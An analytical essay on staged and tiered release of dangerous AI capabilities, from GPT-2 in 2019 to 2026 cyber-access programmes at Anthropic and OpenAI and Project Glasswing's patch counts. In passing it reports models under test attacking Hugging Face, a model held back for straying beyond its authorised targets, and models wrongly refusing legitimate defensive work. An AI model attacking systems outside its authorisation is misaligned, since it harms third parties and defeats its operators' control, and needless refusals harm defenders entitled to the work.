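GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), trained a model about as capable in three hours for $73, and estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. GPT-2 is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous later models are. But its release is unusually well documented, because OpenAI explained its reasons at each stage and other people rebuilt the model before the final stage.

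### Four releases in nine months

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). People were already doing all of this by hand, and OpenAI feared that GPT-2 would make it much cheaper.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Reasons OpenAI gave |
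|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a weak version. Withholding the full one would limit who could copy it at first and allow time for discussion. |
| May | 355 million | The risk was well below that of the full model, and many groups could already train something similar. |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use and had seen several beneficial uses. |
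| November | 1.5 billion | The text was only slightly more convincing than in August, there was no strong evidence of misuse, and publication would help people study detection. |

In February OpenAI said that it was not releasing the trained model, that it was unsure whether this was right, and that it would discuss the decision again in six months. It announced no later steps, so for the first three months outsiders could not know what would lead it to release the model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) notes that the company switched to a "staged release" in May. By November OpenAI was calling the last step part of its "original staged release plan".

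OpenAI was also vague about what would make it stop the release. In May it listed factors it was weighing, such as how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others might publish a similar model, and how much demand there was for harmless uses. In August it said that a finding by one of its research partners or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to release the full model, but it set no threshold for either.

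### What the research partners found

Four institutions studied the full model before its release. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed its news articles. In one group, 72% of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had generated the GPT-2 articles and periodically picked some to show to readers, to imitate how a disinformation campaign might work. The 72% is therefore less informative about fully automated spam, which nobody reads before it goes out.

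The Cornell team also asked people to give text from different versions a credibility score out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model.

That is a reasonable argument about the last step, but its baseline is a version that OpenAI had itself published three months earlier. Measured from the May version, the increase is 0.84 rather than 0.19. A developer that compares each release only with the one before could eventually publish something very dangerous without ever taking a step that looked large. A spammer may also care less about credibility than about how much bad output he has to throw away.

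Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied deliberate misuse. They fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on a narrower set of texts, to represent white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. Automatic detectors were not very accurate on this text, but their results could give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that it was machine-generated. The study established that extremists could adapt the model, but not whether any of them wanted to or whether the output would persuade more people than their existing propaganda.

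Detection in general was not good enough to rely on. The University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors worked on text from fine-tuned models. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

Because people write most text, a detector with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a social network has 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are machine-written, and its detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It catches 950 machine-written posts but also flags 4,950 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts were written by people. With an error rate of 0.1%, it catches 999 machine-written posts and wrongly flags 99 human ones.

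The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. OpenAI examined how GPT-2 wrote about gender, race and religion, and described its own tests as incomplete.

Readers believed the text, extremists could adapt the model, and detectors were too weak to use alone, but OpenAI published the full model anyway. The decision may have been consistent, since much the same was true of the version already in circulation, and a few more months were unlikely to solve detection. Still, it is hard to say what a partner could have found that would have stopped the release.

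### The people who rebuilt it

OpenAI had said from the start that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. How long the delay could last depended on whether those groups chose to publish.

Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich, announced in June that he had trained a copy of the full model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He estimates in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that the project took 200 hours of his time and 600 to 800 euros, plus about a week on a large computing cluster that Google let him use for free.

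OpenAI staff talked to Leahy for an hour, which he appreciated, but he still meant to publish his copy of GPT-2. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, then persuaded him to keep it private, for reasons that had little to do with GPT-2 itself. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before that happened, even when a particular concern turned out to be wrong.

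By then, tests with OpenAI's help had shown that the copy was poor. On one standard text-prediction test, where lower is better, it scored 109.47 and GPT-2 scored 8.63. In *Addendum*, Leahy doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released. But he believed that he could fix it and that others could use it as a shortcut to a better model. Some contributors to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, therefore considered his decision purely symbolic. Others replied that he had still set a useful precedent by publishing his reasoning and waiting for objections.

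I think the precedent is worth something, but Shlegeris's argument needs a limit.

 If researchers had to respect every safety concern, a company could keep rivals from publishing simply by voicing one.

Two master's students at Brown University released their own version of GPT-2 in August, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how the pair, who had never worked on language modelling, adapted the code of Grover, a fake-news generator. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most tests.

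They published the weights because many others could do the same, and because they considered large language models the best tool for spotting machine-written text. They also say they tried several times to ask OpenAI's researchers about technical details, without success.

From then on, anyone could download a model comparable to the full GPT-2, about two months before OpenAI released its own. The capability was therefore unavailable to the public for roughly six months rather than nine.

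Other developers also withheld large models. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which built Grover, at first withheld its large version, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, attributes this partly to OpenAI's argument. Hugging Face chose not to release the large GPT-2. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, on the grounds that it matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

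OpenAI's example influenced people it had no power over. But AI21's reasoning suggests how such restraint can weaken. If each developer feels free to match the largest model already public, each larger release raises the limit for all of them. And although most groups held back, a single publication was enough to end the delay.

### Objections at the time

Some researchers dismissed the February announcement as a publicity stunt. EFF, a digital rights organisation, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before academics could examine it, which led to headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". EFF also said that OpenAI had published a list of general risks rather than a rigorous assessment, and that outsiders therefore couldn't judge how serious the risks were.

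OpenAI's announcement was more measured than the headlines and described the model's failures. Jack Clark, then its policy director, defended the staged release as practice. He told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need many historical examples of handling high-stakes work, and that they had to create examples where none existed. His defense doesn't depend on GPT-2 having been dangerous, but it makes briefing journalists first look worse, since an exercise for researchers should presumably have started with researchers.

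EFF also asked OpenAI to give academics the full model. From May the company shared larger versions with selected partners, and it later published a template legal agreement for such arrangements. This only partly met EFF's request, because OpenAI still chose the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board should decide who gets early access. Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

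Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. OpenAI's finding that detectors improve when trained on text from larger models gives this some support. However, in May OpenAI had published large collections of text from all four model sizes, including the unreleased ones, so researchers could train detectors without the model. They still couldn't fine-tune the full model and test their detectors on the result, and detection was weakest on text from fine-tuned models.

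EFF also objected to OpenAI's use of the phrase "responsible disclosure" in February, because there was no vendor to write a patch and no date for publication. EFF thought no period of secrecy would reduce the risk, because powerful groups would reproduce the work while the public remained uninformed. OpenAI's May plan addressed the lack of a publication date better than the lack of a patch.

Some who doubted the danger still saw value in the staged release. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said staging had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the intention behind it but questioned the fanfare.

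### What the absence of misuse can prove

OpenAI could see very little of what people did with GPT-2, because users ran it on their own machines. It had to rely on what people said or showed in public and experts' guesses about the rest. By November it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

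This kind of monitoring might catch a hobbyist who boasts on a forum, but it is much less likely to catch a government agency or a spammer whose messages pass as human. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that people are misusing the model, and a 25% chance that OpenAI would notice if they were. Hearing that OpenAI has noticed nothing should lower the first estimate only to about 43%.

Even perfect monitoring would not show whether the delay was worthwhile. An absence of misuse could mean either that GPT-2 was never dangerous and the delay was needless, or that it was dangerous and the delay prevented harm.

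Once the full model was public, the earlier delay could protect people only if someone had used it to prepare. OpenAI's updates describe research, testimony to Congress and discussions of publication norms, but no newspaper, social network or email provider that had changed its defences. The company released its 95% detector alongside the full model, so nobody could use it to prepare beforehand. If GPT-2 then did little harm, it's more likely because it wasn't very useful to criminals than because of the delay. In November, OpenAI similarly predicted that misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent.

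Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, returned to the decision in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his view that people can be right about a future risk and still have little chance of predicting when it will arrive. Clark considers this a serious problem when they use imagined risks to justify policy in the present, and he warns that governments rarely give back powers they have been granted. He still supports OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments systematically monitor the spread and effects of AI. Such monitoring might have produced better evidence of misuse than one company could gather by watching public discussion.

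## How do AI companies now decide who gets a dangerous capability?

OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back once people had downloaded it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on servers they or their cloud partners run, so they can set safeguards separately for each customer. Both companies sell the public a model with filters on its dangerous capabilities, and relax some of those filters for customers they have vetted. They therefore have to decide who may use which of a model's capabilities, as well as when to release it.

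### Following a request through Anthropic's system

Suppose an engineer at a retailer thinks she has found a flaw in its payment server and asks Claude Fable 5.2 for a working exploit to confirm it. Fable's filter passes the request to the older Opus 4.8, which may also refuse it because it has its own cyber safeguards. Help Net Security reports that most requests for help with biology research go to Opus 5 instead.

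She can still use Fable to review code, repair known flaws and sort through security alerts.

To get further, her employer can apply to the scheme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Evidence, besides identity | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | A description of the applicant's security work | No default limit | Two days |
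| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Proof of professional testing work, such as an accreditation or credit for a published flaw | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet | Up to 25 | None |

Defense Access is probably enough to confirm her flaw, but developing exploits as a regular part of her job would require Red Team Access. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Some uses are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data.

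Each tier covers Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and determines how strict their safeguards are. A model's name is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In a test of rediscovering 1,829 published flaws, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, yet Opus 5.5 is on general release with safeguards. Mythos 5.2 later reached 89.6%.

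Approval in one field doesn't carry over to another. A security team approved for the highest cyber tier is still subject to the ordinary biology filters, and biologists have to apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

Anthropic also limited some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models, for everyone using Fable and Mythos 5.2. It held back gains in these skills during training, leaving them at about the level of Opus 5.5, so it can't simply unlock them for a vetted customer as it can by relaxing a filter.

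### From no adequate safeguards to fewer blocks

At the start of June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it needed "highly robust safeguards" before it could release Mythos-class models generally, and that it did not have them and knew of no other developer that did. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June.

The two announcements are easier to reconcile given that Anthropic sacrificed some precision in Fable's filters. It had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, because the same cyber skills serve defenders and attackers. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic tuned the first filters conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes people using Claude to draft letters or plan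 holidays. A security analyst would presumably have triggered them far more often.

Anthropic then made its safeguards more precise while the public was using the model. Fable 5.1 intervened in 85% fewer medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 cut blocks by a further 55%, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and about 40% in biology.

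These percentages count all blocks, both mistaken and correct, so they can't show whether the filters still stop as many harmful requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 blocks used to consist of 900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. A fall of 55% leaves 450 blocks. If those are 350 harmless requests and the same 100 harmful ones, the filters have become more precise and are as strong as before. If they are 400 harmless and 50 harmful, half of the harmful requests now get through.

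Monitoring matters more when filters are relaxed, so Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in the cyber programme except organisations that already have an exemption. An alternative that keeps the records on the customer's own servers is in private testing with companies including Salesforce and Stripe. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet let Anthropic's staff review automated warnings, so for now the programme there is open only to exempt organisations, whose records Anthropic doesn't keep.

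### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products launched in May 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers: Daybreak Blue for most defenders, and Daybreak Red for those who do advanced vulnerability research or authorised test attacks.

The tiers relax two kinds of safeguard. Filters around a model can block a request before the model answers it, and OpenAI can switch these off for a particular customer. The model has also been trained to refuse some requests, and it still does so when the filters are off. For Blue, OpenAI removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading public model. For Red, it trained a separate version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less and to be better at some specialised tasks.

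OpenAI measured the difference using advanced requests, such as asking for ways around a login. Out of 200 such requests, the ordinary Sol would answer three, Sol with Blue four, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 190. Blue therefore makes almost no difference to the most sensitive work. It can still be useful, since it is meant for more routine defence and OpenAI chose these requests for their difficulty.

Days before this announcement, OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, because safety tests suggested that its hacking ability could be critical. The company had also paused the training of new models for two weeks after models it was testing attacked Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who attributed the delay of some weeks to that pause and to extra safety work. OpenAI was therefore waiting until it was ready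 itself, rather than until defenders were.

At first, only a small group of "alpha testers" could use all of Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI said that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but did not name the others. It said it would widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration".

The general release came much sooner. On 3 September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. This wider group got the model with its standard safeguards. A few days would have given the first organisations little time to fix anything, so the public's protection depended almost entirely on those safeguards.

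By the end of November, the terms that OpenAI published for its tiers were as follows:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
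| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Nearly three months after Astra's release, most Blue users still had access to no more of its cyber ability than the public did. In August OpenAI described both the Blue and Red tiers as open to approved individuals, but by November it had limited Red to organisations, with some exceptions.

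GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on 5 November, has the strictest terms. An organisation in Daybreak Red needs a further approval for this model, and OpenAI checks its security arrangements before turning the model on. Requests must come from approved internet addresses. Customers whose data OpenAI doesn't keep must set up safety processing that works without retention. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* adds that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber is better than Astra at most cyber tasks, even those that Astra doesn't refuse.

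### What a capability threshold triggers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, sorts models by level. Astra was the first to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. GPT-5.6-Cyber had reached only "High", the level below.

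OpenAI sells Astra, a Critical model, to any paying customer but restricts GPT-5.6-Cyber, a High model, to Daybreak Red. Access depends on how much a person could do with a model while its safeguards are in place, and GPT-5.6-Cyber has fewer safeguards.

The Critical level triggered stronger protection. OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted saved copies of it, and required it to pass a test of its behaviour before staff could use it. The company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so safeguards can be stricter than the standard ones as well as looser.

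The threshold may soon stop distinguishing between OpenAI's models. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a model for everyday work that costs a quarter as much to use. Both are Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes an internal test on recently published browser flaws, in which the models tried to run code of their choice on the target. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5% and GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5%. Sol therefore did better than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had treated as exceptional eleven weeks earlier.

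OpenAI has also stopped a release for reasons unrelated to recipients. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Vetting recipients does little about this problem, because an honest security firm can ask such a model to test one server and find that it has attacked another.

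### Three approaches, and three kinds of defender

A 2025 framework called "differential access" offers a more systematic way to choose recipients. Its premise is that developers usually ask what harm a capability could do, but not which defenders could safely use it. Defenders may then go without a tool that attackers can get by other means.

The framework has three approaches. For lower-risk capabilities, a developer "promotes access" by opening the model widely and encouraging defenders to adopt it, for instance by paying part of the cost. For medium-risk capabilities, the developer "manages access" by checking who the users are and controlling what each may do. For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer "denies by default", admitting a few defenders after rigorous vetting and monitoring them continuously. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments have access.

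The choice depends on the developer's goal, the model, and the defender. Defenders differ in how much others depend on them and in how well they can use the capability securely, which the framework calls maturity. Keystone defenders score highly on both. Force multipliers, such as independent researchers who look for flaws in widely used code, matter less as targets but make many other people safer. Low-maturity critical actors, such as a small water company with one computer technician, have weak security even though society depends on them.

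These last organisations are the hardest case because the framework normally requires more maturity for more capable models, so the strongest tools reach them last, although they may need help the most. Its solution is to let someone else operate the model. A government or developer could keep a very capable system to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences with simulated attacks, and start-ups could receive early access and money to build products for critical infrastructure.

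Anthropic and OpenAI have moved in this direction. Under Anthropic's rules, an approved security firm can apply to run the model on a customer's systems, and the customer receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. OpenAI lets companies including IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into their security products, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. The water company then doesn't need a vetted login or an AI expert, but it still has to install the repairs, and the technician may not have time.

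The framework lets developers combine the approaches, and both companies use all three at once. Anthropic promotes Fable for ordinary code review, manages Defense Access, and denies the abilities in Specialized Access by default. The underlying model may be the same in each case.

### What does vetting measure?

Anthropic's checks mainly establish who the applicant is and whether the work is legitimate. Individuals show a government ID and may have to take a live photograph. Organisations give their registration number and describe what their security team does. In-house teams applying for Red Team Access must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves every test in advance.

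A second group of requirements guards against stolen logins and careless staff. Red Team applicants must carry out background checks and use devices that the organisation controls. Applicants attest to these controls themselves, but the software enforces some of the rules. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit in one of the two higher tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

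Applicants are asked for evidence of skill only at Red Team Access, and this is mostly skill at attacking. A certificate in test attacks shows that someone can use an exploit competently, but it is little evidence of whether the organisation will repair what it finds. None of Anthropic's listed requirements directly measures how quickly an applicant installs patches. OpenAI comes closer to assessing whether the recipient will use the capability well. It asks about an applicant's cybersecurity capabilities and weighs the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" along with identity, risk and purpose, but it doesn't publish how much weight it gives this ability.

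This emphasis is reasonable if the main danger is that an attacker gains access. It is less suited to using a head start well, because a well-documented security firm with no power to change anyone's software could qualify more easily than an overworked maintainer whose code runs on millions of machines. Anthropic reduces this problem by admitting open-source maintainers as individuals.

Applicants can fail without having done anything wrong. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the legal environment among its criteria, including the risk that someone could force an organisation to hand over its access. Critics of MAPP had the same worry about Microsoft's Chinese partners. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, since they may pass the capability on.

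### What wrong refusals cost defenders

When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company asked Anthropic's models for help with its response. They refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. Analysing an attack can look much like preparing one, because the defender has to handle the same malicious code and work out what it does.

Defense Access now covers this kind of work, but only for those who already have access. Although a two-day target is fast for a background check, it is slow for a company that still has an intruder in its systems. Vetting therefore helps in an emergency mainly if the defender applied beforehand, and an organisation that has never suffered a serious attack may see no reason to apply.

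Anthropic warns approved users that the filters may still block permitted work. In Daybreak, approved users don't get the reduced safeguards until an administrator enables them, and in OpenAI's coding app the user also has to switch them on. These steps limit accidents and the damage from a stolen account, but people can get them wrong during an incident.

Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can make it less useful to defenders. In one cyber evaluation, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Forlini notes that this caution may also block legitimate work. The trade-off is clearer with GPT-6.2. According to the system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI tightened what both models refuse by default after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's rules. OpenAI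 concedes that the tighter defaults limit some legitimate vulnerability research and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber tasks. Defenders without Red therefore got a less useful security tool, even though the underlying model is better at hacking.

Some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Whether they are right depends on the task. A filtered frontier model may still be the better tool for reviewing code and writing patches, which the standard safeguards allow. But if it refuses to check whether a flaw can be exploited, a weaker model that will do so is more useful for that task.

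### Which conditions anyone can check

The conditions for admitting a particular customer are fairly public, at least in Anthropic's lower two tiers. Applicants can read which documents they need, how many people may use the model and which security controls they must have. Anthropic also announced that the requirements for Defense Access would become stricter on 15 December 2026. OpenAI publishes what Critical means and which tier changes which model's behaviour, but gives less detail about the evidence it expects.

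Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on judgement to decide who gets their highest tier of access. Anthropic reviews every new application for its tier, Specialized Access, together with the US government, and doesn't say what decides the outcome. Members of Project Glasswing moved into that tier without a new review for current models. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI hasn't published what an organisation must show to get GPT-6 Cyber.

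The conditions for moving a whole capability to the next group are even vaguer. Companies say they want "highly robust safeguards" and "the right calibration", but they don't give a number that would count as success. One reason is that attackers could learn from an exact pass mark how much a filter lets through. Another is that a developer that has promised a date may feel bound to keep it even after discovering a new problem. But the vagueness means outsiders can't tell whether a company opened access because the safeguards had improved or because a rival had released something similar.

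None of these conditions depends on how many software flaws defenders have fixed. A developer following Landolt and colleagues' argument for a head start would check how many machines were still unpatched, or at least how many serious flaws were still unfixed, before widening access. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made wider access depend on their own safeguards and the security of each customer's account.

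## Did the defenders-first release of Claude Mythos Preview buy enough time?

Anthropic publishes a count of the flaws that defenders have fixed in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, so outsiders can roughly check how defenders used their head start with Claude Mythos Preview. Companies that repair their own code fixed a lot in the first weeks. Open-source maintainers did much worse, and by November they had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Most maintainers probably heard about their flaws only after an open-weight model could carry out the same simulated attack as Mythos Preview.

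### What Anthropic gave, and to whom

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The eleven launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than forty other organisations got access to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic says many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by then.

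Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also gave $4 million in cash, of which $2.5 million went to two open-source security initiatives through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Almost all of the support therefore paid for running the model rather than for people to fix what it found.

The announcement described flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel that maintainers had already patched. The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

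On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They joined eight weeks after the launch partners and a week before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, so they would have had almost no head start if Fable's filters had failed.

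### What the partners found

By 22 May, according to Anthropic, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Most had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

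The ten thousand is a count of flaws found, and Anthropic didn't say how many the partners had fixed. Outsiders can't count the fixes either, because most of the flaws are in the partners' own code and companies often repair such flaws without announcing them. There are some signs of repair work. A Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft said it expected its monthly batches of patches to keep growing.

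The best evidence that the head start helped comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison wasn't controlled, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. But Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws before the public had a model of this class, and Firefox normally installs updates automatically.

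### From 6,202 suspected flaws to 75 patches

Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. These were its results for the two most serious grades as of 22 May:

| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rates the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| A security firm or Anthropic has checked it | 1,752 |
| The check confirms a real flaw | 1,587 |
| The check confirms high or critical severity | 1,094 |
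| Anthropic has reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers have patched it | 75 |

The biggest drop comes at the first check because nobody had yet looked at 4,450 of the 6,202 findings, so it doesn't measure the model's accuracy. Of the findings that people did check, 165 were not real flaws and 493 were real but less serious than the model had rated them. Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to prove high or critical in severity, which assumes that the unchecked findings will hold up at the same rate as the checked ones.

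The 530 reports include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked because some maintainers had asked for everything at once, so not all 530 are among the 1,094 confirmed flaws. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

Each report takes a lot of work. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, check that no fix exists and write an explanation for the maintainers. The maintainers then have to understand the flaw and design a patch that doesn't break anything else. Many are unpaid, and they were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports. This is why some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

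Anthropic gave two other reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still well within the 90 days that its disclosure policy allows, and Anthropic may have missed patches that maintainers released without an announcement. Since maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530, Anthropic's two-week average for patching serious flaws presumably covers the ones that were patched quickly.

Repairs went much faster when the code's owners ran the scan themselves. In three weeks, business customers used Anthropic's code-scanning service to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. The service ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public and weaker than Mythos Preview. Being able to change their own code probably helped these customers more than a better tool for finding flaws would have.

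### The count in November

By 2 November, every report that Anthropic had sent before its May update was more than five months old, so the 90-day period no longer explained the missing patches. The table compares the November totals on the public dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) with the 22 May totals that The Decoder recorded. Both sets are larger than the figures above because they include flaws of every severity. The November totals also cover findings by other Claude models.

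| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review (included above) | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers patched 532 more flaws in these 164 days, or about three a day, while the number of reports grew by about 21 a day. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, they would cover only about 40% of those reports. Some of the other reports were probably false alarms or duplicates, and Anthropic may not know about every patch.

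Reporting flaws to maintainers is also a bottleneck. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. Some of the other 4,100 or so may not need a report, since the firms' total includes flaws that someone else has already reported.

A harsher count that circulated in November came from VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives only 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings and calls this "a staggering failure". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), by a German author who runs a competing scanning service, traces the difference to two ways of counting. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public register of findings, whereas the 629 include every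 flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Dividing fixes by 37,966 also makes little sense, because nobody outside Anthropic has reviewed most of those findings. Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws they had been told about.

The register includes more than 1,600 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of its own findings. VulnCheck also cites these duplicates as a sign that other people find the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. The duplicates don't measure such rediscovery, which would matter because the case for fixing a flaw depends partly on how likely someone else is to discover it. They do suggest that maintainers had been receiving the same flaw more than once. Anthropic's total of reported flaws fell between October and November, when it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn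 findings.

In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their project and check the results themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that by then Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked findings at their request. Maintainers who get findings this way don't have to wait for Anthropic's reviewers, but they have to do the reviewing themselves.

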